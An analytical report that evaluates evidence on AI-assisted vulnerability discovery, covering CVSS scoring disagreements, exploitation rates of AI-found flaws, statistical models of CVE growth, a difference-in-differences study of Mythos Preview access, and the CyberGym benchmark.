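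Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that the company's NOVA, which belongs to both groups, confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. This sample is much larger than Securin's, but even a complete breakdown by type couldn't show whether NOVA's models or its harness were responsible for the mix of vulnerability types.

An evaluator could still usefully compare AISLE and Anthropic from public records by looking up the CWE labels for both companies' records, converting them to the base level and reporting how many are missing or too vague. The few projects on both lists, such as OpenSSL and FreeBSD, would give the most informative comparison, though they may have too few records for firm conclusions. For the full lists, the evaluator would need to show results with and without the largest projects. FFmpeg alone makes up a third of AISLE's records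 since June, so AISLE's profile could largely reflect the mistakes in one video library.

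## Severity and exploitation

A CWE label shows what kind of mistake a programmer made, but not how much it matters. An out-of-bounds write could crash an image viewer or give an attacker control of a server. Evaluators can roughly measure importance by the CVSS score, which is usually assigned around the time of disclosure, and by evidence of real attacks, which comes later, if at all. By both measures, AI-found flaws look about as important as others so far, though the exploitation data can't rule out a fairly large difference.

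High CVSS scores don't reliably predict attacks, because a base score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it would do, but not how likely anyone is to try it. In mid-2026, Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's threat research group, counted about 3,700 CVE records with a score of 9 or above. For 95% of these, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days, gave a probability below 5%. Only 32 had a probability of 50% or more, and 25 of those were already in CISA's KEV catalog.

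### Who decides the score

The CNA, CISA and the NVD can each score the same flaw. Under CVSS version 3.1, the scorer makes eight choices, such as whether an attack works over a network, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these choices into a number.

Suppose an AI system finds a memory error in a video library. An attacker can reach it over a network without logging in or meeting any special conditions. The score still depends on two more judgements:

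| What the attacker can do | Must the victim open a file? | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the program | Yes | 6.5 | Medium |
| Crash the program | No | 7.5 | High |
| Take full control | Yes | 8.8 | High |
| Take full control | No | 9.8 | Critical |

If a report proves only that the software crashes, the scorer has to guess whether a skilled attacker could take control of it. NVD analysts said they may assume the worst case when key information is missing (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

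Zhang and colleagues compared the NVD's scores with CNAs' scores for 44,180 records dating up to January 2025. For 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), the median record differed from the NVD's version on at least one of the eight choices. Many other records had only the CNA's score. If the NVD agreed with all of those, the share would be 48%.

Some of these disagreements are reasonable. The supplier often knows better than the NVD what conditions an attack requires, and a Linux distribution that turns on extra protection by default may be right to score a flaw lower than the original project did. Other disagreements come from unclear definitions, such as what counts as user interaction in cross-site scripting.

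Even a single organisation's scores can vary for no visible reason. The study found 159 groups of Microsoft records that shared a description, CWE type and product. In 75 of these groups, Microsoft made different scoring choices for different records. Microsoft may have had good reasons that its short, standardised descriptions left out, but outsiders can't check.

The type of issuer matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' regression, when issuers disagree with the NVD, vendors score flaws about 2.3 points higher than research organisations do, or 1.5 points higher if the issuer scores the flaw before the NVD does. The paper says that vendors score flaws about 1.2 points higher than the NVD and research organisations about 1.1 points lower, but these figures are differences from other types of issuer, not from the NVD. The equation also has a constant of about −1.5. Including it would put vendors'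 scores close to the NVD's or slightly lower, and research organisations' scores well below the NVD's.

A gap that large could turn a Medium flaw into a High one, so pooling scores from different issuers can make one AI system's findings look more severe than another's when they aren't. The problem is harder to spot now that NIST no longer routinely adds a second score. AISLE and Anthropic act much like research organisations when they assign identifiers to flaws in other people's software. Past research organisations tended to give low scores, but not all of them were selling the tool that found the flaw, so the pattern may not hold for AISLE and Anthropic. It is safer to compare findings that the same issuer scored, as in the curl and OpenSSL cases.

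### Are AI-found flaws more severe?

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of CVE records rated Critical or High rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share still rose, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026, so the increase wasn't caused by issuers that give high scores publishing a larger share of the records. The share also rose among flaws of the same type.

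Throughout 2026, AI-attributed records had about the same share of Critical and High ratings as other records from the same issuers. Comparing records from the same issuers removes much of the effect of differences in scoring habits, and some of the effect of which software the AI systems searched.

Google's researchers found that the vulnerabilities discovered by AI in their data were more serious, which they attributed largely to how research programmes choose targets and deploy the systems. The same-issuer result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two studies measured severity differently.

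The same-issuer comparison group, like Google's, probably includes unlabelled AI discoveries. If 66% of AI-found flaws and 51% of human-found flaws were Critical or High, and a third of the comparison group were unlabelled AI discoveries, the group's share would be 56%, and the true gap of 15 points would look like 10. Unlabelled AI use can therefore shrink the measured difference, though it would have to be very common to hide a large one completely.

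AI-attributed records can't explain much of the overall rise in severity, because they made up at most 2.8% of records in any quarter. Even if all of them had been Critical or High and the Critical or High share of the other records had stayed at 46%, the overall share would have reached only 47.5%. The rest of the increase must come from unlabelled AI discoveries, other changes in what people find, changes in scoring, or missing scores. The percentages cover only scored records, and some recent Linux kernel records had no score yet.

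Lbath and colleagues think the trend is consistent with AI and other new tools uncovering severe flaws that had stayed hidden. As further evidence, they report that Critical and High flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase reflects growth in the total number of records. The share of old flaws among records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the kernel, the age is known for just 2% to 3% of records.

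### VulnCheck's exploitation report

Garrity looked at all 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its KEV list in the first half of 2026. He also checked his combined list of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He compared this with the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities and concluded that the data doesn't suggest AI-discovered flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

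The two percentages look almost identical, but they have different kinds of denominator. The 1.3% is the share of a particular list of flaws that attackers have used. The 1.4% is the number of new KEVs in the half-year divided by the number of CVE records published in the same half-year, which must have been about 35,000. Many of those KEVs were older flaws, as the full version of Garrity's report shows:

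| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | KEVs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

A record published in the first half of 2026 can't be in the last row, so at most 347 of the 35,000 new records, or about 1%, were on the list by the end of June. About 200 were added within 31 days of publication, so the true share is probably between 0.6% and 1%. The AI-discovered flaws therefore look slightly more likely to be exploited than others, but the list of AI-discovered flaws may include some from 2025, which attackers had longer to exploit.

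Only 14 AI-discovered flaws were exploited, so the 95% interval for their exploitation rate runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. AI-discovered flaws could therefore be somewhat less likely to be exploited than others, or more than three times as likely.

The way people identify AI discoveries may also raise the rate. Apache ActiveMQ is one of the eleven products in which Garrity found exploited AI-discovered flaws. The flaw Sunkavally found there drew attention partly because attackers exploited it. If people take more interest in how exploited flaws were found, those flaws are more likely to end up on a list of AI discoveries.

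The figures are even less useful for comparing AI systems. Garrity traced 126 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had used one of them, CVE-2026-26980 in the publishing platform Ghost. At a rate of 1.3%, the expected number would be 1.7. The difference is too small to suggest that Anthropic's discoveries matter less than anyone else's.

### Does a low rate mean the flaws are unimportant?

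Garrity calls AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". That's a fair reply to predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but a low exploitation rate doesn't show that the vulnerabilities AI finds are unimportant.

One reason many flaws are never exploited is that vendors fix them first. The Next Web reports that Google staff found most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update. But a patch protects only people who install it, so the article overstates its case when it argues that attackers never reach a flaw the vendor has found and patched. Chrome normally updates itself, but many businesses' servers depend on an administrator to install patches.

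Hacktron AI found a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. According to Markovic, one group of attackers used the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. An AI system had found the flaw before these attackers were seen using it, but that didn't protect every customer.

Attackers also prefer some kinds of software to others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) counts 163 KEVs in content management systems and 68 in network edge devices such as firewalls, which together make up 47% of VulnCheck's list. An AI system that mostly searches C libraries could have a low exploitation rate because attackers mostly target other software, which is a reason to compare exploitation rates within one kind of software. A flaw in a widely used library can still be harmful.

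Many of the AI discoveries were also very new. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing, MDASH and Daybreak all started partway through the half-year. The median KEV on VulnCheck's list had been public for 80 days when the first evidence of exploitation appeared, and any flaw published after April 11 had fewer than 80 days before the end of June.

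The same delay helps explain why the overall ratio has fallen from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, new KEVs rose by 10% and CVE records by 45%. If attackers can work on only a limited number of flaws at once, the ratio will fall even if the average new flaw is as dangerous as before.

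Finally, every exploitation list is incomplete. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines, called canaries, to see what attackers try. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on its canaries using 61 of the 495 KEVs, but only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalog. Detection also depends on who monitors the software. The WordPress specialists Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report 90 of the 495. A flaw in a library embedded in other companies' products may have nobody watching it as closely.

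### Figures from autumn 2026

Google's later data lists 141 exploited vulnerabilities for January to August 2026, already more than the 127 for all of 2025. The number that Google rates High risk rose from 28 to 75. But the 141 are only 0.23% of 2026 disclosures, about a sixth of VulnCheck's ratio. Much of that gap must come from differences in what each organisation counts as exploitation and how much of it they can see, so comparing an AI rate from one list with a general rate from another would be misleading.

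Much of the growth came from n-days, flaws that attackers start using after disclosure. Zero-day exploitation rose from an average of 8 flaws a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from Google's totals leaves roughly 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and disclosures, according to Greig. If so, publishing more AI discoveries could also give attackers more flaws to exploit, at least until users install the fixes.

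Evidence on whether attacks are getting faster is mixed. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in CISA's catalog, where the annual median stayed between 2 and 5 days from 2022 to 2026. Their figure is much lower because they included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record.

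The security company Rapid7 reports similarly fast attacks for the third quarter of 2026. It found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). High-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

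None of these autumn figures separates AI-found flaws from the rest. A better test would match each AI-attributed record with others from the same issuer, month and severity level, then check how many from each group appear on the same exploitation list within the same number of days. The 2,290 AI-attributed records from 2026 would be enough to detect a large difference. If attackers exploited 1% of them, the count would be about 23, and at 2% it would be about 46. A rate of 1.3% would give about 30, which would be hard to distinguish from 23 because chance alone often shifts a count that small by five or more.

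## Estimating AI's effect when records name no finder

The 2,290 AI-attributed records for 2026 leave out vulnerabilities found by people who used AI and didn't say so. Researchers can avoid this gap by ignoring credits and estimating whether total disclosures rose more than they would have without AI. Nobody can observe a 2026 without AI, so the estimate depends on the baseline they choose. The options so far are an earlier year, a forecast, a fitted trend, or companies that lacked the same AI model.

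The simplest comparison is with the previous year. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. About two thirds of the largest issuers published more than before. But six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) produced two thirds of the increase, so changes at a few organisations could explain much of the increase.

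### Signs of AI in the totals

Vendors' records for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, while third parties' records grew by a factor of 1.6. Until then, third parties' records had grown faster since 2022, and vendors' records had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. Vendors could always read their own code, so Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery.

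The 2.8 figure may overstate this, because the classification applies to whole issuers. An issuer counts as a third party if the CVE Program does not list it as a vendor, open source, hosted service or consortium, or if it covers WordPress plugins. GitHub probably counts as a vendor, although it mostly assigns CVE IDs to flaws in other people's projects.

The age of the bugs is evidence against another explanation for the surge, that developers are writing worse code, perhaps with AI's help. If that were the main cause, most of the additional flaws would be recent. But reports of old, severe flaws also surged, and old flaws made up a larger share of the records with a known age, so discovery of existing flaws had increased. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code, but Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of this yet in the code they could date.

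Records with credits listed 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. The number of finders grew by a factor of 2.6, while the number of records grew by a factor of 2.1. The share of credits going to first-time finders rose to 70%, after falling every year from 2022 to 2025. Some of these finders may not be beginners, however. Microsoft's records tend to omit credits, so an experienced researcher who had worked only on Microsoft products could appear to be a first-time finder.

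### More discoveries or more identifiers?

The total can also rise because organisations give CVE numbers to flaws that people already knew about. Gamblin (2026) argued this in early May in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast 13,873 records for January to April, but the actual number was 20,293, or 46% more.

Gamblin attributes the excess "almost entirely" to two issuers. GitHub went from 785 records in those months of 2025 to 4,313, partly because it was adding CVE numbers to old advisories that had only a GHSA identifier. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837 by numbering flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Neither change requires anyone to find more vulnerabilities. But the two issuers together added only about 4,300 records, two thirds of the 6,420 above the forecast.

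It's also unclear how much of GitHub's growth was a backfill. VulnCheck reports that GitHub was receiving a surge of new vulnerability reports in the same period. Both could have contributed, and neither source gives the number of records from each. Comparing dates could distinguish them, since a backfilled record should have a GitHub advisory much older than its CVE record.

The months since then are a better test. Gamblin fitted a new model to the data up to April and projected 65,632 records for the year, assuming issuers would continue as they had in the spring. The table compares some of his monthly projections with the counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a public dataset last updated on December 5.

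| Month in 2026 | Gamblin's projection | Records published |
|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 |

The year's total passed Gamblin's projection in September, and from May to November issuers published more than twice as many records as he expected. The issuing practices he described explain much of the early rise, but they can't explain most of the later rise unless the backfill, which he expected to level off, grew enormously after April.

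### Looking for a break in the trend

Another approach is to ask when growth sped up. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits a segmented Poisson model to the number of records published each month since 2017. A Poisson model is a standard choice for counts, and "segmented" means that the growth rate can change at some date. With one change, such a model usually has this form:

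log E[N_t] = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

E[N_t] is the expected number of records in month t, and τ is the month of the break. The expected number is multiplied by e^b each month before the break and by e^(b + c) each month after it, so a positive c means faster growth after the break. Empirical Security chose among possible models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters.

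The estimated break was in October 2022, about two years before Google's Big Sleep made its first discovery in real software. Something other than AI discovery must have caused that acceleration, so a later acceleration would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Empirical Security also examined the 100 most prolific CNAs individually and found that 24 had accelerated in the previous 18 months. The others had held steady, declined, or, like VulnCheck, been accelerating since they started publishing.

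The analysis probably doesn't cover the autumn, because it describes Firefox 150, released in the spring, as recent. The method also has limits that don't depend on the data. Empirical Security points out that the model implies exponential growth, which can't last, and that it works poorly for issuers with irregular schedules, such as Oracle.

The Poisson assumption also overstates the significance of ordinary fluctuations. If monthly counts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4,000, they would usually stay within about 130 of that mean. In Epoch AI's data, the count was 3,009 in November 2025 and 5,432 a month later. Because the Poisson model allows for so little noise, a few large batches can look like a change in trend, so the figure of 24 may be too high. A model that allows for extra variation, such as a negative binomial, would be safer.

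Even a perfectly dated break establishes only when publication sped up, not why. An issuer that hired more staff in January would produce the same curve as one that started using AI that month.

### Severe flaws at major vendors

Epoch AI counts only High and Critical flaws from 21 notable organisations. These are makers of widely used software or hardware, such as Microsoft, Apple and Intel, and four open-source issuers: Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. Each must have published at least 50 CVE records since 2020. Epoch AI uses the issuer's own CVSS score where there is one and a third-party score otherwise.

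Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the monthly count for this group had peaked at about 490. The count reached around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, the latter five times the earlier peak. Epoch AI first reported June's count as more than 3.5 times the peak, but later changes to old vulnerability records raised that peak from 440 to 490 and lowered the ratio to just over three.

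In Epoch AI's later figures, which cover all issuers, High and Critical records peaked at 8,492 in October and fell to 7,995 in November. That may not be a real decline, because the number of records without a usable score rose by a larger amount.

Epoch AI's choice of organisations answers Gamblin's objection quite well. It includes GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products and leaves out VulnCheck, so neither the backfill nor VulnCheck's new role can explain the jump. Empirical Security criticises unnamed analysts for adding up a chosen set of CNAs and declaring an AI spike. That criticism is fair if analysts choose the CNAs after seeing which ones grew. Epoch AI's criteria don't depend on growth in 2026, though they still involve judgement about which vendors are notable.

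The count can detect a sudden change in severe disclosures by large vendors, and there clearly was one. As Epoch AI acknowledges, it can't show how much of the change came from AI finding more vulnerabilities and how much from people looking harder. The timing can't isolate the effect of Mythos either, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 and opened its own programme for trusted partners on May 7.

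### Companies with and without Mythos Preview

Mosk adds the comparison group that the other analyses lack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some companies and its terms barred others, so one can compare how much each group's disclosures changed. This difference-in-differences design uses the barred group's change to estimate how much the other group's disclosures would have changed without the model.

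The treated group has 13 members, which Mosk calls Glasswing firms: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, IBM, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Treatment starts in April 2026 for all of them except IBM, which joined in May.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could gain access later. Almost any large non-Chinese company could be among the about 150 additional organisations that Anthropic gave access to on June 2 without naming them.

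The data cover October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. With 280 firms and 12 months, there are 3,360 firm-months. Mosk estimates this equation:

log(1 + N^k_it) = α_i + δ_t + β (Glasswing_i × Post_t) + ε_it

- N^k_it is the number of vulnerabilities of type k in firm i's products published in month t. Adding 1 lets the equation include months with none, since the logarithm of zero isn't defined.
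- α_i is a constant for each firm, which absorbs the fact that Microsoft always discloses more than Lenovo.
- δ_t is a constant for each month, which absorbs anything that affects all firms equally.
- Glasswing_i × Post_t is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it gained access, and 0 otherwise.
- β is the effect of access, and ε_it is whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

Comparing two firms shows what β measures. The figures are average vulnerabilities per month from Mosk's list of firms. "Before" means January 2024 to March 2026, and "after" means June to September 2026.

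| | Before | After | log(1 + N) before | log(1 + N) after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (Glasswing) | 27.8 | 74.8 | 3.36 | 4.33 | 0.97 |
| Lenovo (Chinese) | 5.6 | 8.0 | 1.89 | 2.20 | 0.31 |

Here β is 0.97 − 0.31 = 0.66. Since e^0.66 is about 1.93, Cisco's disclosures rose by about 93% relative to Lenovo's. Relative to Huawei's, which fell from 18.6 to 12.0 a month, they roughly quadrupled. An estimate from a single pair is unreliable, so the regression uses all 280 firms.

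### How much disclosures rose

Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784, so the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 3.3 times the earlier level. For a firm with the pre-launch average of 29 vulnerabilities a month, that is about 36 more each month.

The average Glasswing firm went from 29 a month to 116, a much larger rise. The two figures differ mainly because logarithms give every firm the same weight, while Google and Microsoft dominate the average. A Poisson version of the regression, which gives more weight to large firms, estimates an increase of about 210%.

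The Poisson version also avoids a weakness of log(1 + N). If every firm's disclosures doubled for reasons unrelated to Mythos, a firm going from 100 to 200 would gain 0.69 on this scale, but one going from 1 to 2 would gain only 0.41. The average Chinese firm had 0.6 vulnerabilities a month, so a worldwide increase in disclosures could look like an effect of access. The Poisson estimate is larger, so this weakness can't have produced the result.

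High-impact vulnerabilities, those with an above-median score for potential damage, rose about two and a half times, so the additional flaws weren't mostly trivial. They also weren't mainly a backlog, since the number of flaws published more than 90 days after the CNA reserved an identifier barely changed, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22.

Fixing also kept up, at least for flaws that became public. Vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day. These figures exclude flaws that nobody has fixed or disclosed yet, so there could still be a bottleneck in fixing.

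The rise is harder to explain by access to Mythos alone when the flaws are split by who found them. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm-month, as one would expect if those teams had a much better model. But flaws credited to outsiders, most of whom didn't have Mythos, also tripled, from 18 to 54, and made up more of the total rise.

Some of the outside reports may have come from other Glasswing members, but reports from individual researchers tripled too. It seems likely that people using publicly available AI were also searching these companies' products more, or that the companies had become faster at handling reports. In either case, β includes more than what the companies found with Mythos.

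### Where outside researchers went

Mosk also studied 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one vulnerability published in 2024. He calculated the share of each researcher's 2024 findings that were in Glasswing firms' code, then tracked the researchers' credits from January 2025 to September 2026.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there than we would expect based on researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code and were just as likely to be active in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they didn't have to compete with a vendor using Mythos.

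This doesn't contradict the tripling of outside reports, because newcomers submitted most of the additional reports. The effect is also small in absolute terms. Even for the 981 researchers who found most of their 2024 flaws in Glasswing firms' products, it amounts to about one fewer finding in those products every two years.

The evidence for the 57% fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise in disclosures. The exposed researchers' output in Glasswing code was already declining gradually during 2025, perhaps because researchers selected for a productive 2024 will tend to look less productive later, so part of the fall might have happened anyway.

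### Did attackers use the additional flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 1.8 points.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 flaws, the share is 1.4%. If vendors then publish 3,000 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.5%. Mosk found a similar pattern, with no measurable change in the number of exploited vulnerabilities relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, though the data rule out only a large change, such as a doubling.

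The result is still somewhat reassuring because it suggests that attackers mostly ignored the additional flaws in the first few months, but it isn't evidence that Mythos has prevented attacks. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall, and so far it hasn't. Mosk notes that before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

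The Chinese firms are also a poor comparison for exploitation. The first evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after publication for their products, but on the day of publication for Glasswing firms' products. In the main window, only eight vulnerabilities in the Chinese firms' products were known to be exploited within three months. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the three-month fall is statistically significant, but the one-month fall isn't. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

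### What else could explain the rise in disclosures?

Mosk reran the main comparison in several ways, which helps to show how much depends on the design.

| Version | β | Change in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, Chinese comparison firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| Allowing Glasswing firms their own growth trend since January 2024 | 0.687 | +99% |
| Pretend launch a year earlier | −0.034 | −3% |
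| 26 large non-Chinese comparison firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Separating out an effect from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared | 0.486 | +63% |

Anthropic chose large American companies with strong security teams as partners, and their disclosures might have grown faster even without the model. The trend and the pretend launch are evidence against this. So is the timing, because the two groups' disclosures didn't diverge significantly until March, when Anthropic's partners already had the model.

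The 40% estimate is lower than the main estimate mostly because it covers only the first two months of access. It stops there because the comparison firms, which are large Western vendors, might have gained access in June. Against the Chinese router makers, the monthly effects in the first two months were 0.24 and 0.52, which average 0.38, close to the 0.339 that corresponds to 40%. The Western vendors resemble the Glasswing firms more closely than the Chinese firms do, so the lower estimate would otherwise seriously challenge the main one. It is also less certain, since some of Mosk's tests find it significant at the 5% level and others do not.

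Mosk found no sign that China tightened its disclosure rules in 2026, though the policy could have changed. Since 2021, the rules have required vendors to report flaws to the government within two days. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), and the share published through independent issuers stayed about the same.

One of those issuers, however, was VulDB, whose identifiers for Chinese products fell from 172 in April to 18 in July before recovering in August. The drop would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison for a few months, even if AI had no effect.

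A change in CVE policy at the Glasswing firms is harder to rule out. A vendor that used to fix its own discoveries silently might have started giving them CVE numbers in spring 2026. That would raise the internal count and shorten the median wait for publication, just as better discovery would. Policy changes can also lower the count. According to the news site Forkast, Cisco now groups flaws by CWE category instead of numbering each finding, so its count may understate what it found. The best check would be to ask each firm whether and when its rules for numbering internal finds changed.

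Other AI models are probably the biggest obstacle to attributing the effect to Mythos alone. Chinese firms couldn't use any of Anthropic's models, so the comparison with them partly measures access to Claude in general. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February, the estimated effect of Mythos falls from 119% to 63%. This split is uncertain because the February estimate includes March, when partners were already using Mythos, so it may include some of Mythos's effect.

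The Glasswing firms also had other tools, such as Microsoft's MDASH and Google's Big Sleep. Oracle wasn't among the 13 firms, but its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 719 from June to September. The Next Web reports that Oracle's July update alone fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier. Oracle might have joined Glasswing in June, or it might have found the flaws with other models.

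### Why these methods can't rank tools

Together, the growth in disclosures, its timing and Mosk's comparison are strong evidence that access to frontier AI greatly increased the number of vulnerabilities large vendors disclosed. The size of the effect is less certain, and how much of it was due to Mythos is even less certain.

These methods cannot show whether AISLE is better than Mythos, or Mythos better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, because a record that names no finder counts the same whichever system found the flaw. Mosk's design can measure the effect of Mythos only because Anthropic controlled who got it and announced when. No equivalent list shows which companies began using AISLE or XBOW, or when.

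Such a list would allow a similar study of a specialised tool, but comparing its β with Mosk's would still be a mistake, because the effect depends on how many undiscovered flaws a firm's code contains, how many engineers check the results and which tools the firm already had. In Mosk's sample, Google and the Linux Foundation had the same model, but Google went from 70 disclosures a month to 671, while the Linux Foundation went from 8.9 to 9.5. Ranking two tools this way would require assigning them at random to similar firms, and even then the result would apply only to firms like those.

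## Tests built from past vulnerabilities

A test built from past vulnerabilities can measure a system's recall, which live records can't show because nobody knows how many flaws the searched code still contains. The evaluator takes a version of a program from before its developers fixed a set of known flaws, has each system search it, and checks the results against the list of those flaws. Every system also searches the same code, which rarely happens in live work.

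The list of known vulnerabilities is never complete, since old code can contain flaws that nobody has noticed. Recall on a test therefore applies only to the kinds of flaws that people have already found.

### CyberGym

Several AI companies, including Anthropic, report scores on CyberGym when they release a model. To build it, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, took 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each vulnerability is a separate task:

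1. The agent receives the source code from just before the fix, a working copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix.
2. The agent looks for the flaw in the code, which has a median length of 387,491 lines.
3. It writes an input that should trigger the flaw, such as a malformed image file, runs the program on it, and revises the input if nothing happens.
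4. The test software runs the input on the program from before the fix and on the program from after it. Both versions include sanitizers, which stop a program when they detect a memory error. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't.

The last condition matters because a program can crash for many reasons. An input that crashes only the old version almost certainly triggers the flaw that the developers fixed.

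In one task, the description named the function `ReadMNGImage()` and explained that one part of the image file had to be shorter than five bytes. GPT-4.1 found the function and a sample file in the right format, then built a similar file with a part that was too short. The program didn't crash, so the agent added one more byte, and the program crashed.

This takes skill, but the description had already identified the function to read and the flaw in it. CyberGym's main score therefore measures how well agents reproduce known flaws, not recall, the share they would find unaided. It doesn't measure precision either, because failed inputs aren't penalized. A harder setting, Level 0, omits the description, and GPT-4.1 reproduced far fewer flaws there. The public leaderboard uses the setting with descriptions.

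### From 12% to 97%

In 2025, the best pairing of model and harness solved 11.9% of the tasks. A later version of the paper, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), reported a best score of 22.0%. The June scores in the table below come from LLM Stats (2026), and the August scores come from TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*.

| When | System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness | 11.9% |
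| 2026 paper | GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness | 22.0% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% |
| August 2026 | Microsoft's MDASH | 91.0% |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR | 97.0% |

Specialised systems held the top six places in August. The results reported by TrendAI, a security company, don't support its conclusion that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. AESIR leads the best frontier model by 12.5 points, and the frontier models' scores rose by about 60 points after the 2026 paper, though their harnesses probably improved too. AESIR relies mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos 5. Anthropic published a score of 66.6% for Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and later revised it to 73.8% after changing its harness settings. By the revised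 figure, AESIR gains about 23 points over its main model, and some of that may come from the other models it uses.

AESIR also had help that a model starting from nothing doesn't have. TrendAI took 60 rounds of development to reach 97%, and AESIR could use what it learned from each solved task to help with others in the same project. It would probably do less well on projects it had never seen.

The leaderboard counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so every system's score depends on how many attempts it had. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would solve about 94% of tasks (1 − 0.4³) with three attempts. Two scores are comparable only if the systems had the same number of attempts, which the leaderboard lists next to each score.

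### Crashes, memorisation and saturation

A fuzzer found every flaw in CyberGym, and a sanitizer can detect each one. Nearly all are memory errors in C and C++ programs, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system is good at finding missing permission checks. AESIR solved about 30% of the tasks without using a language model, mostly by fuzzing from inputs that had worked on related bugs. That result is less surprising given that a fuzzer had originally found all of these flaws, though TrendAI presents it as a lesson about when AI is unnecessary.

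*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can exploit 40 web application flaws from CVE records, all with a CVSS score of at least 9. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies paid bounties of $10 to $30,485, and has a separate detection task. With only 40 flaws each, these tests can't distinguish systems of similar ability.

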